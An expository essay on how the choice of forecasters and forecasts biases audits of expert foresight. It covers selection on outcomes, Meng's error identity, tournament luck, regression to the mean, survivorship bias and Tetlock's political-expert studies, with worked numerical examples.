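# Choosing Which Forecasters and Forecasts to Audit When Testing for Expert Foresight

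## What an audit of expert foresight must establish

An audit of expert foresight compares past forecasts with what happened to judge how much skill the forecasters had. Researchers have audited political scientists, technology analysts, science-fiction writers and people who predict the arrival of advanced AI, and have reached very different verdicts. Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between experts, and some from the difficulty of the questions. A good deal of it may come from how the auditors chose which forecasters and forecasts to score.

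Much of the public argument about expert foresight relies on examples rather than an audit. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, noticed that people who think long-range forecasting works list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. The political scientist Paul Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, cites John Maynard Keynes's 1919 warning that the Treaty of Versailles would bring great privation and danger to Europe as a success, and demographers' often inaccurate projections of population over decades as a failure.

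Neither example proves much. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, point out that nobody in 1919 could have foreseen the events between Keynes's general warning and the rise of the Nazi Party, so it is unclear how much he predicted. And some population forecasts were accurate, such as one from 1980, quoted by Muehlhauser, that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, within about 4 percent of the true figure.

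*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, by Karnofsky, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants to know how good past thinkers were at prediction, without selecting people who are "famous because they got some big things right." Choosing forecasters because they proved right, or because they proved wrong, is selection on the outcome. Audits that try to avoid this can still disagree. Karnofsky commissioned a study of three science-fiction writers along Cowen's lines and thought their record fine, while Dan Luu, whose essay is the subject of *Linkpost Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, judged the record of futurists quite bad.

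### Some experts, the typical expert, and the experts people listen to

"Experts can foresee the future" might mean that some experts can, that the typical expert can, or that the experts with the largest audiences can. Some experts might have foresight even if the typical expert has none, and those with the largest audiences might do better or worse than the typical one.

In an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes the main result of his first large study as serious overconfidence among political experts on average. He then says that later tournaments suggested one can spot and cultivate forecasting talent. Both findings can be true because a poor average can hide some very good individuals, but readers still confuse them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range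 Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, complain that reviewers of the first study often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

A claim about the typical expert is a claim about an average, so a random sample is a good way to test it. Each case on the auditor's list has a known chance of selection, which lets the auditor estimate the average for the whole list and the margin of error, as Statistics Canada's survey guidance, *Sample design*, explains. If 50 of 100 randomly drawn forecasts proved correct, the estimated rate for the full list would be 50 percent, give or take about ten points. Making the same inference from handpicked cases requires assuming that they are representative, which Statistics Canada describes as "often false."

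A random sample is a poor way to find out whether *some* experts have foresight. If 2 in every 100 do, a sample of 50 people would miss them all more than a third of the time, and when it did include one, her record might look much like that of somebody lucky. The auditor instead has to score a great many people and pick out the best. But luck always contributes to the top of a ranking. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a contest with 200 forecasters and ten questions, in which the top three may owe as much to luck as to skill. If all 200 were calling coin tosses, about two of them would get at least nine right. The winners therefore need a hold-out test on new questions that played no part in picking them.

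The hold-out test needs plenty of questions too. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 990 forecasters in a geopolitical tournament. A person's accuracy in one season correlated at .70 with their accuracy in the next, but at only .13 with the accuracy of any single forecast in it (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The .70 may slightly overstate how much skill persists, because the researchers scaled each person's score by the share of questions answered, and diligence probably persists too.

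An audit of the experts people listen to should sample them in proportion to their audience. For example, an auditor drawing from television appearances could give a guest watched by five million people five times the chance of selection of a guest watched by one million. There is some reason to expect these experts to do worse than experts in general. In a passage from Tetlock's 2005 book that Stafforini quotes on his website, "balanced" thinkers, who tend to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other," were less overconfident (r = .37) and also less in the limelight (r = .28). Tetlock thinks overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. In *The problem with punditry*, he also accuses the media of often favoring bad ideas, especially when the truth is messy. But a correlation of .28 is modest, so many careful experts could still appear on television.

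### Population, frame and the ways of sampling

The population is all the forecasters or forecasts that the auditor wants a conclusion to cover. The sampling frame is the list or archive from which the auditor takes cases, and it may miss part of the population. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Conducting Surveys* gives the example of income tax evaders. No list of them exists, so an auditor may have to use a list of filers whom the government is already pursuing and decide whether that is good enough. Someone auditing forecasts has much the same problem, because there is no complete list of people who have made forecasts.

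There are four main ways to get the cases:

- **Collecting forecasts under a plan fixed in advance.** The auditor chooses the people and the questions first, then waits. Nobody can pick a forecast for having come true when its date has not arrived. The drawback is that a study of 25-year forecasts takes 25 years.
- **Taking a convenience sample**, meaning cases that are famous, remembered or easy to obtain. This is quick, and it is the method most exposed to selection on the outcome.
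- **Full-corpus extraction.** The auditor goes through a defined body of writing and records every forecast in it. That rules out picking favorites within the corpus, though the choice of corpus can still favor one side.
- **Drawing at random from a frame.** This supports conclusions about the frame. Whether they extend to the population depends on what the frame leaves out.

Pre-registration, publishing the plan for selection, scoring and analysis before the results are known, helps with all of these. Karvetski and colleagues started from 424,764 written explanations of forecasts. Their registered filters kept only each person's first explanation on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463. Filters that remove this much data would give a researcher a lot of room to steer the result if they were chosen after seeing the scores. Registration also makes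 departures from the plan visible, though it doesn't prevent them. Muehlhauser reports that a follow-up study he commissioned used slightly different source documents from the ones in its registration.

### Following 100 predictions down to 12

Cases drop out before anyone computes a score. Some experts never make forecasts, and some forecasts are never written down or their records are lost. The auditor picks among the rest, and some of those turn out to be impossible to score.

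Suppose an economist makes 100 predictions over her career, and 60 come true. She makes 70 of them public. The other 30 all predicted that little would change, and no editor wanted them, though 25 came true. *Three reasons expert predictions are often wrong* (Cook, 2009) describes this filter: an expert who concludes after long thought that little will change is unlikely to appear in the press.

A forecaster made 70 public predictions, 30 in unrecorded lectures and radio talks and 40 in print that survives. The auditor is short of time and reads only the two books that people still remember, which contain 20 predictions. People remember those books partly for their correct predictions, so 14 of the 20 are correct. Eight of the 20 are too vague for two judges to agree on, including five that came true in the sense she meant, which leaves 12 that the auditor can score.

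| Stage | Predictions left | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Made public | 70 | 35 | 50% |
| Surviving in print | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Picked by the auditor | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Clear enough to score | 12 | 9 | 75% |

The auditor reports 75 percent for a forecaster whose true figure is 60, without having scored any prediction wrongly. The losses biased the rate in different directions. Editors' lack of interest in dull predictions made her look worse, and the fame of two books made her look better. The unrecorded lectures did not affect the rate, because that loss happened to fall equally on right and wrong predictions. Her colleagues who never forecast anything are missing from the table, and searching her papers further would not add them.

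A prediction can be unscorable because it is vague, but also because the condition it depends on was never met. Poast recalls that John Mearsheimer, a leading theorist of international relations, predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale violence. Mearsheimer's first footnote said the argument presumed the end of NATO. NATO instead expanded, and Western and Central Europe stayed at peace. One could call the forecast a miss, and Poast is inclined to call it accurate, but "untested" seems safer.

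### Hit rate, baseline, Brier score and AUC

The hit rate is the share of scored forecasts that the auditor judges correct, and it depends on how the auditor treats near misses. The State of AI Report, an annual investor-run review of the field, grades its own predictions and by 2026 had counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gives half credit for partial hits, which yields a hit rate of 57 percent. The rate would be 48 percent if only full hits earned credit, and 59 percent if partial hits were left out of the calculation entirely.

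None of those figures means much without a baseline, a simple rule that a skilled forecaster should beat. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of 42 questions. Someone who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and always answered "no change" would have been right on 37 of them, or 88 percent. The list included only countries that could plausibly go nuclear. If the researchers had asked about all 200 or so states, the same rule would have been right more than 98 percent of the time.

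When forecasters give probabilities, an auditor can do better than right or wrong. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts:

(f − x)²

Here *f* is the probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90 percent scores .01 if the event happens and .81 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50 percent scores .25 whatever happens. For rare events, .25 is very easy to beat. On the 42 nuclear questions, forecasting zero every time scores about .12, and forecasting the true frequency of 12 percent every time scores about .10. Tetlock and colleagues note, however, that nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

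AUC, short for "area under the curve," measures how well a forecaster can tell events that will happen from events that won't. It is the chance that she gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. Suppose she gave probabilities of 70 and 40 percent to two events that happened, and 50, 20 and 10 percent to three that didn't. She ranked five of the six possible pairs correctly, all except the 40 and the 50, so her AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all her probabilities would not change her AUC, so AUC cannot detect overconfidence.

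AUC also depends heavily on the questions. On the 25-year nuclear forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97 for specialists, who were forecasting in their own field, and 0.89 for generalists, who were informed but forecasting outside theirs. They warn that easy questions push everyone's AUC toward 1, since ruling out a Norwegian nuclear weapon, for example, takes no expertise.

### Obstacles that a good sample does not remove

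Muehlhauser tried to learn from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, but mainly found seven reasons why he couldn't. The wording is too imprecise, the facts are hard to check, forecasters rarely quantify their confidence, and there is usually no baseline. Incentives for accuracy are weak or unclear, few studies can show what made some forecasts better than others, and it is hard to know how far any of it applies to today's forecasts. Even perfect random sampling would not avoid these problems.

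When a forecast is vaguely worded, the auditor must either drop it, which changes the sample, or settle on a reading, which allows hindsight to influence the result. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser points out, it comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources available for checking it gave substantially different figures, and one of them covered only people aged 15 and over.

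A hit rate is hard to interpret when forecasters don't state their confidence. Being right half the time is a poor result for someone who claimed to be 90 percent sure and a good one for someone who claimed 50. Words like "likely" are a weak substitute for numbers. In one older study cited in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), "likely" averaged 72 percent, and in another the middle half of answers ran from 55 to 85 percent. "Possible" is even less precise. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, cite research in which people split between readings near zero and readings near 50 percent. Karnofsky is less troubled by this, because he cares more about whether people made non-obvious predictions that came true than about whether they knew how confident to be. That is reasonable for testing whether foresight exists at all, but less helpful for deciding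 how much weight to put on a particular forecast.

Missing baselines are the hardest to repair afterwards. Tetlock's early questions came with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a state's borders would stay the same, expand or contract, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. A 1964 forecast that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" will exist by 2000 has no list of alternatives, and nobody polled the public at the time to find out how surprising it sounded. An auditor can estimate the difficulty now, but events tend to look inevitable once they have happened.

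## How selection creates or hides apparent skill

The economist with 100 predictions looked better than she was mainly because the auditor collected 70 percent of her correct printed predictions but only 30 percent of her wrong ones. A short formula gives the effect of this kind of imbalance on any set of forecasts.

### Collecting hits and misses at different rates

Suppose a share *p* of all the forecasts in a population are correct. An auditor has a probability *a* of collecting each correct forecast and a probability *b* of collecting each wrong one. Out of *N* forecasts, *pN* are correct, and the auditor can expect to collect *paN* of them. The remaining (1 − *p*)*N* are wrong, and the auditor can expect to collect (1 − *p*)*bN* of those. Dividing the correct forecasts in the collection by all the forecasts in it gives

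observed hit rate = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose an auditor finds a share *a* of the correct forecasts and a share *b* of the wrong ones. If *a* equals *b*, the auditor observes the true hit rate. Otherwise the error depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. For example, if 100 of 1,000 forecasts are correct, the true rate is 10 percent. An auditor who finds 90 percent of the correct forecasts and 10 percent of the wrong ones has 90 of each and reports a hit rate of 50 percent. An auditor who finds 9 percent of the correct forecasts and 1 percent of the wrong ones has only 9 of each but reports the same hit rate.

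The formula also shows how collecting famous blunders can make experts look less accurate than they are. If experts are right 90 percent of the time, but a collector is nine times as likely to come across any given miss as any given hit, the experts will also seem to be right 50 percent of the time.

| True hit rate | Hits 9 times as likely to turn up | Hits 3 times as likely | Equally likely | Misses 3 times as likely | Misses 9 times as likely |
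|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 75% | 50% |

So an observed rate of 50 percent could come from forecasters who are nearly always wrong, nearly always right, or anything in between.

Both kinds of imbalance occur in practice. Madey and Gilovich (1993), in *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information*, ran four experiments on how well people remember information that fits or contradicts their expectations. When an expectation was not tied to a particular time, people had better memory for information that fit it. That should favor hits when an auditor works from memory, especially with forecasts that something will happen "someday." The management scholar Jerker Denrell (2013), in the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just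 Lucky*, gives an example of the opposite imbalance. He thinks people who doubted that Elvis or the Beatles would succeed were probably making sensible predictions given the data available. Other people dug up those predictions once the musicians became famous, but nobody digs up correct predictions that an obscure band would stay obscure.

An auditor rarely knows *a* and *b*, but can work out how large *a*/*b* would have to be to explain a result without skill. This is easiest with odds, meaning hits divided by misses, because the observed odds are the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. Suppose an audit finds a hit rate of 75 percent where a baseline would get 50. The observed odds are 3 to 1 and the baseline's are 1 to 1, so the forecasters might have no skill if hits were three times as likely as misses to enter the collection. That ratio would be surprising if the auditor had read an archive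 from end to end, but not if they had asked colleagues for memorable examples. A hit rate of 55 percent is much easier to explain by selection, because it requires a ratio of only 1.22.

### Reading a third of an archive

Many auditors read part of a body of writing and hope that the part resembles the whole. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how far off they will be. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the gap between a sample's average and the population's average is always

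ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample (not a forecast, as in the Brier score). The standard deviation σ measures how much the cases vary. For hits and misses it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 when half the forecasts are correct and smaller otherwise. ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and being correct. It is zero if correct and wrong forecasts are equally likely to be included, and positive if the sample favors correct ones.

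Suppose an auditor scores 1,000 forecasts from a corpus of 3,000, half of which are correct. Then *f*, the fraction scored, is one third, and √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is about 1.41. A correlation of 0.05 between being scored and being correct would raise the measured hit rate by 0.05 × 1.41 × 0.5, or about 3.5 percentage points. A correlation of 0.2 would raise it by about 14 points, so the auditor would report 64 percent instead of 50.

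Correlations like these sound small, and a modest preference for correct forecasts is enough to produce them. In this corpus, the auditor would get a correlation of 0.05 by selecting 36 percent of the correct forecasts and 31 percent of the wrong ones. Selecting 43 percent of the correct ones and 24 percent of the wrong ones would give 0.2. The largest possible correlation here is about 0.71, which would require every forecast in the sample to be correct.

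Reading more of the corpus reduces the error only slowly. With a correlation of 0.2, the auditor would still be 5 points off after reading 80 percent of it. The error disappears only when the auditor has read everything, which is the main reason to use full-corpus extraction.

A large sample can make the auditor more confident in a wrong answer. Meng used a large survey of voters in the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to pollsters. Even with a correlation that small, pooled polls covering 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The auditor with 1,000 forecasts out of 3,000 has the same problem. At a correlation of 0.05, those 1,000 forecasts are worth about as much as 190 drawn at random, and at 0.2 they are worth about 12.

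Meng's identity is algebraic, so it holds however the sample was selected. It takes the scores as given, so a judge who scores too generously adds a separate error. The bigger problem in practice is that the auditor can't estimate ρ from the sample, because it contains no excluded forecasts for comparison. Pollsters have to wait for the election result to estimate ρ, but an auditor with access to the full archive can score a small random sample of the unread two thirds to see whether the hit rate there is different.

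### Luck among many forecasters

An auditor can create apparent skill even when every score is correct and no record is missing, simply by looking at many people and reporting on the best. Suppose 1,000 people each call ten coin flips. The chance that any one of them gets all ten right is 1 in 1,024, so on average about one person will. The chance of at least one perfect record is

1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62%

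Someone who heard only about that one person would calculate odds of a thousand to one against luck, but that calculation is right only if the person was chosen before the flips.

The journalist Dan Gardner's *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* applies this to an octopus that became famous for picking winners at the 2010 soccer World Cup. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 256 chance of getting eight calls out of eight right, but millions of people were predicting the same tournament, so some were bound to finish with perfect records.

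Gardner compares Paul to Bill Miller, a fund manager who beat the S&P 500 stock index 15 years in a row. If 1,000 managers each had an even chance of beating the index every year, the probability that at least one would beat it in all 15 years of a period chosen in advance is about 3 percent. But nobody chose Miller's 15 years in advance. If the managers worked for 40 years and a 15-year streak at any point would have made one of them famous, the probability rises to about a third. This doesn't prove Miller was lucky, but it means an auditor has to count the periods in which a streak could have occurred as well as the people.

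Winners' own accounts don't help much to distinguish skill from luck. In experiments described by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, people who had guessed random events correctly tended to credit skill. They also thought they could pass on information that would help others guess correctly.

The forecasters in the examples so far had no skill, but luck can also determine who wins when some forecasters are very good. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The best contestant knew the true probability of every event, and the worst was typically off by 30 percentage points. In a contest between two people, a forecaster whose typical error was 5 points smaller had about a 75 percent chance of winning, and one whose error was 10 points smaller had about a 90 percent chance. But the winner of the whole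 tournament was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate of the 300, and the very best contestants never won.

The best contestants all give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants are more spread out, and a few of them will happen to err in the direction of what happened. Aldous gives a simple case in which every event has a true probability of 50 percent. A perfect forecaster always says 50 and gets a Brier score of .25. Someone who says 40 or 60 at random averages .26, but has about a 15 percent chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 100 questions. With a few hundred such people in the tournament, somebody will beat the perfect forecaster by a wide margin.

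Good forecasters probably win real tournaments more often than they do in Aldous's model. He assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but people who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves fewer chances for one of them to win by luck. The paradox also disappeared when he made even the best contestants substantially inaccurate, though the very top contestants still won less often than one would guess. It seems safest to treat a tournament win as evidence of skill, but weaker evidence than a win in most sports.

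### Why top scores fall on new questions

Forecasters whom an auditor picks for their high scores will usually score lower the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because a high score usually reflects some skill and some good luck, and only the skill carries over.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 forecasters are guessing on yes-or-no questions and the other 100 are skilled enough to be right 70 percent of the time. Each forecaster answers ten questions, and the auditor picks those who got at least nine right. A guesser has about a 1 percent chance of doing that well and a skilled forecaster about a 15 percent chance, so the auditor picks roughly 10 guessers and 15 skilled forecasters.

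| | Average hit rate |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 forecasters | 52% |
| The 25 or so winners, on the ten questions used to pick them | 92% |
| The same winners, on new questions | 62% |

On new questions, the guessers among the winners would average 50 percent and the skilled forecasters 70, for an overall average of about 62. An auditor who reported the 92 percent would therefore overstate the winners' accuracy by about 30 points. A hold-out test removes this error because the winners were picked partly for their luck on the first ten questions, and they are no more likely than anyone else to be lucky on the next ten.

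After falling from 92 to 62 percent, the winners are still 10 points better than the full group, and those 10 points are a fair estimate of what selecting them achieved. The fall doesn't mean that they became less skilled. If all 1,000 had been guessing, the winners would have fallen to 50 percent, like everyone else. The economist Burton Malkiel, quoted by Scientific American, describes something close to that among actively managed funds, where the winners in one period are not the same as the winners in the next. The "superforecasters," whom researchers chose for their high scores in a geopolitical tournament, maintained their performance much better.

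How far high scores fall depends on how well scores in one round predict those in the next. As a rule of thumb, an auditor can estimate a forecaster's next lead over the average by multiplying the current lead by the correlation between rounds. In the geopolitical tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, that correlation was .70, so an auditor would expect someone two standard deviations above average in one season to finish about 1.4 above it in the next. With a correlation near zero, almost the whole lead would disappear.

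A hold-out test can still mislead if the outcomes of the new questions are closely tied to those of the old ones. An economist who always predicts high inflation might top the ranking in one quarter of an inflationary year and pass a hold-out test in the next quarter because inflation is still high. The test can also mislead if the auditor uses its results to pick the best performers a second time and then reports their scores from that same test, because those forecasters were again chosen for having high scores.

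### Correct calls of extreme events

The forecasters with the most impressive hits may be worse than average. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a person who weighs all the available information will seldom predict one. People who overreact to a striking clue predict them often and are sometimes right.

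Suppose two forecasters are predicting a quantity that usually stays near its average, such as inflation. Both see the same clue, which is half information and half noise. The careful forecaster allows for the noise and predicts only half the departure from average that the clue suggests. The excitable forecaster predicts the full departure. If everything follows a bell curve, the outcome will be more than two standard deviations above average about 230 times in 10,000 rounds.

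| | Careful forecaster | Excitable forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes correctly called | 14 | 145 |
| False alarms | 9 | 640 |
| Typical error, in standard deviations | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If the two types were equally common, an auditor searching for people who had foreseen an extreme outcome would find about ten excitable forecasters for every careful one, even though the careful ones are more accurate. The auditor could identify the excitable forecasters by their false alarms, but would miss those by starting from the hits.

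Denrell and Fang tested the idea with two laboratory experiments and with interest-rate and inflation forecasts by the Wall Street Journal's panel of economists. The forecasts covered three years, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The analyst who correctly called the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell reports that this analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the other analysts. Another panelist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest to the actual outcome in the last period by predicting high inflation when most others did not. He credited his prediction to a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

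The field evidence is thin. The 41.5 percent figure is for a single analyst, and a reviewer on the investing site Daily Speculations complained that the study covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and wondered whether the researchers had chosen the starting date selectively. The argument from the model is stronger, but it depends on forecasters differing mainly in how they react to clues. If some forecasters had much better information, they would also call many extreme outcomes correctly, with few false alarms. Denrell's claim that even two successful bold predictions are more likely a fluke therefore seems too general.

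Bold forecasts may also come from incentives instead of poor judgment. Denrell says he and Fang used the newspaper's panel because its members had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce, who studied interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts from the same panel, found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions. An independent economist might reasonably accept several forgotten misses for one famous hit. Either way, an auditor can learn little about the rest of the record from a famous hit.

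The problem gets worse when a disaster prompts the audit. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that after the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press gave great attention to economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior ability. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

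Lerch and colleagues simulated what happens when people check forecasts only after extreme events. One forecaster knew everything knowable about each outcome, and another added a large constant to each of those ideal forecasts. Over all 10,000 cases, the ideal forecasts were off by 0.64 on average and the exaggerated ones by 2.51. But in the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the ideal forecasts were off by 1.35 and the exaggerated ones by 1.16, so an auditor who checked only those cases would choose the wrong forecaster.

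*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that this gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because nobody checks their forecasts if the crisis never comes. The mistake is easy to make even where data are plentiful. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) lists studies from 2024 and 2026 that scored weather forecasts only for occasions when an extreme event occurred.

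Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. To judge economists on financial crises, an auditor would collect every crisis they predicted and count how many occurred. Looking up who predicted the 2008 crisis would leave out the false alarms.

### Funds that closed

It is hard to measure how much this kind of selection matters for expert forecasts, because the missing forecasts can't be examined. Mutual funds are a useful parallel, since researchers have recovered the returns of most of the funds that no longer exist. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues assembled records for 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end of that period, 725 had disappeared, mostly by merging or liquidating. They had underperformed the survivors by about 4 percent a year.

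An investor who looked only at surviving funds would overestimate how well funds perform. Carhart and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the kinds of stocks the funds held, the full set fell short of the market benchmark by 0.15 percent a month. The surviving funds fell short by only 0.07 percent a month, so leaving out the others hid about half of the shortfall.

The bias also grew with the length of the sample, from 0.07 percent a year in one-year samples to about 1 percent a year in samples covering more than 15 years. The researchers think this is because funds tend to close after several bad years instead of one, so a short sample contains few of the closures that poor performance will eventually cause. Long-range forecasting may have a similar problem. An auditor who looks up the old forecasts of people who are still prominent after 25 years leaves out those who lost their audience,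 sometimes because they were wrong.

Survivorship can also hide skill. Carhart and colleagues found that looking only at surviving funds made performance seem less consistent from one period to the next than it was. Including the closed funds does not fully solve the problem, according to research by the economist Juhani Linnainmaa, summarized by Larocco (2013) in *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)*. Some of those funds had skilled but unlucky managers and closed before the luck could even out. Linnainmaa estimated that the complete records therefore understate funds' true performance by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percent a year. Similarly, if a capable forecaster gives up after a bad first year, even an auditor who finds every forecast she made will underrate her.

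## Tetlock's studies of political experts questioned in advance

An auditor who collects forecasts before the outcomes are known doesn't have to rely on the ones people later remember. Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting predictions from political experts and checking who had been right, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the forecasts were for one to five years ahead. He also collected a small set of 25-year forecasts, which he and three colleagues scored after the last of them came due in 2022.

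### Recruiting the experts and writing the questions

Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that Tetlock recruited 284 experts who commented or advised on politics and the economy for a living. They came from universities, government and think tanks, according to the book's opening chapter, excerpted in Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience. By 2003 they had made 82,361 forecasts, or about 290 each.

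Many of the experts were wary of taking part. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which looks back on the project, explains that Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation. There was no public contest, and nobody outside the project could find out which experts had done well or badly.

Most questions had three possible answers, usually more of something, about the same, or less. In an interview with Van Nuys (2005), *Social Psychologist Dr. Philip Tetlock on the Predictive Errors of Political Experts*, Tetlock gave the example of a country whose government debt is 35 percent of GDP. The expert had to say how likely the debt was to stay within 5 points of that figure over the next ten years, rise above that range, or fall below it. Other questions covered inflation, unemployment, the size of armed forces, and whether a party would stay in power. Tetlock avoided questions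 like where events in Poland were heading, because he wanted answers that one could later look up in a political encyclopedia.

The experts rated each question's three possible answers from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Ratings of 7, 2 and 1 meant probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. The experts also answered questions outside their own fields, so specialists on Russia made forecasts about South Africa and vice versa. This let Tetlock compare specialists and generalists on the same questions.

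### Experts against the dart-throwing chimp

Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. The most famous is the "dart-throwing chimp," which gives each of the three answers an equal chance. Collins describes the others in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a detailed summary of Tetlock's book.

| Baseline | How the experts did against it |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every answer (the "chimp") | Slightly better |
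| Undergraduates at Berkeley | Much better |
| Experts from other fields | About the same |
| Simple rules, such as "no change" or "the recent trend continues" | Worse |
| More sophisticated statistical models | Much worse |

Tetlock told Van Nuys in an interview that experts do "somewhat better than chance," though they are sometimes as bad as the chimp. The popular summary of his book is that experts did no better than the chimp, or even did worse. Van Nuys had introduced the interview by telling listeners that famous experts do worse than dart-throwing monkeys. The journalist Jonah Lehrer wrote that the pundits picked the right answer less than 33 percent of the time, so a chimp would have beaten the vast majority of them. In the later paper on the 25-year forecasts, Tetlock complained that reviewers had exaggerated how badly the experts did, and he and his colleagues denied that the book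 showed experts to be no better than chimps.

But Tschoegl and Armstrong, who are forecasting researchers themselves, also report that the experts "frequently did worse" than someone who assumed that all three outcomes were equally likely, so the reviewers did not invent the comparison. This finding and Tetlock's statement could both be true, because the score also penalizes overconfidence, so an expert can choose the right answer more often than the chimp and still get a worse score.

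Tetlock told Van Nuys that when experts were 70 percent confident of something, it happened about half the time. Suppose an expert gives 70 percent to her favorite answer and 15 percent to each of the other two. Her favorite is right half the time, compared with a third for the chimp. Yet her Brier score, averaged over the three answers, is about .228, slightly worse than the chimp's .222, because her overconfidence outweighs her extra knowledge. Experts who were 90 percent confident were right about 70 percent of the time. If they split the remaining 10 percent evenly, they would score about .175, much better than the chimp.

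The experts' most confident forecasts also contained a lot of information, even though many were wrong. According to a book review reproduced in Iowa City Public Library's *Superforecasting*, about 15 percent of the events that experts said had little or no chance happened, as did about 73 percent of their "sure things". If the experts had assigned these labels at random to three-answer questions, about a third of the events in each group would have happened.

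So the chimp summary is wrong about what experts know, though it is a fair warning about how much confidence to put in them. The comparisons with simple rules and outsiders are more damaging, because someone who had never studied a country could often have beaten the specialists on it by predicting that nothing would change. Experts may know that change is unlikely and still be tempted by an interesting reason to expect it.

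The averages also hid a difference between two types of expert. Tetlock called experts who relied on one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes," after an essay by Isaiah Berlin. The foxes were more accurate, though even they did not beat the simple rules. They were also better at changing their minds. When events surprised them, foxes adjusted their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory required given their earlier statements, while hedgehogs adjusted theirs by about 19 percent.

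The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95 percent of the individual hedgehogs, and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehogs made extreme mistakes in different directions, so these mostly cancelled out. An auditor who scores a group's average forecast may therefore rate the group much more highly than one who scores each member separately and averages the scores.

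### What collecting forecasts in advance fixes

Tetlock recorded every forecast before the outcome was known, so correct and wrong forecasts were equally likely to enter his collection. In the earlier formula, *a* equals *b*, so the observed hit rate is the true hit rate for the questions asked. An audit of old books or newspaper columns cannot guarantee that the two rates match.

The file was useful because the experts' memories were unreliable. According to Collins, many later claimed to have given what happened a higher probability than they really had. An auditor who interviewed them afterwards would have recorded forecasts that looked more accurate than the ones they had made.

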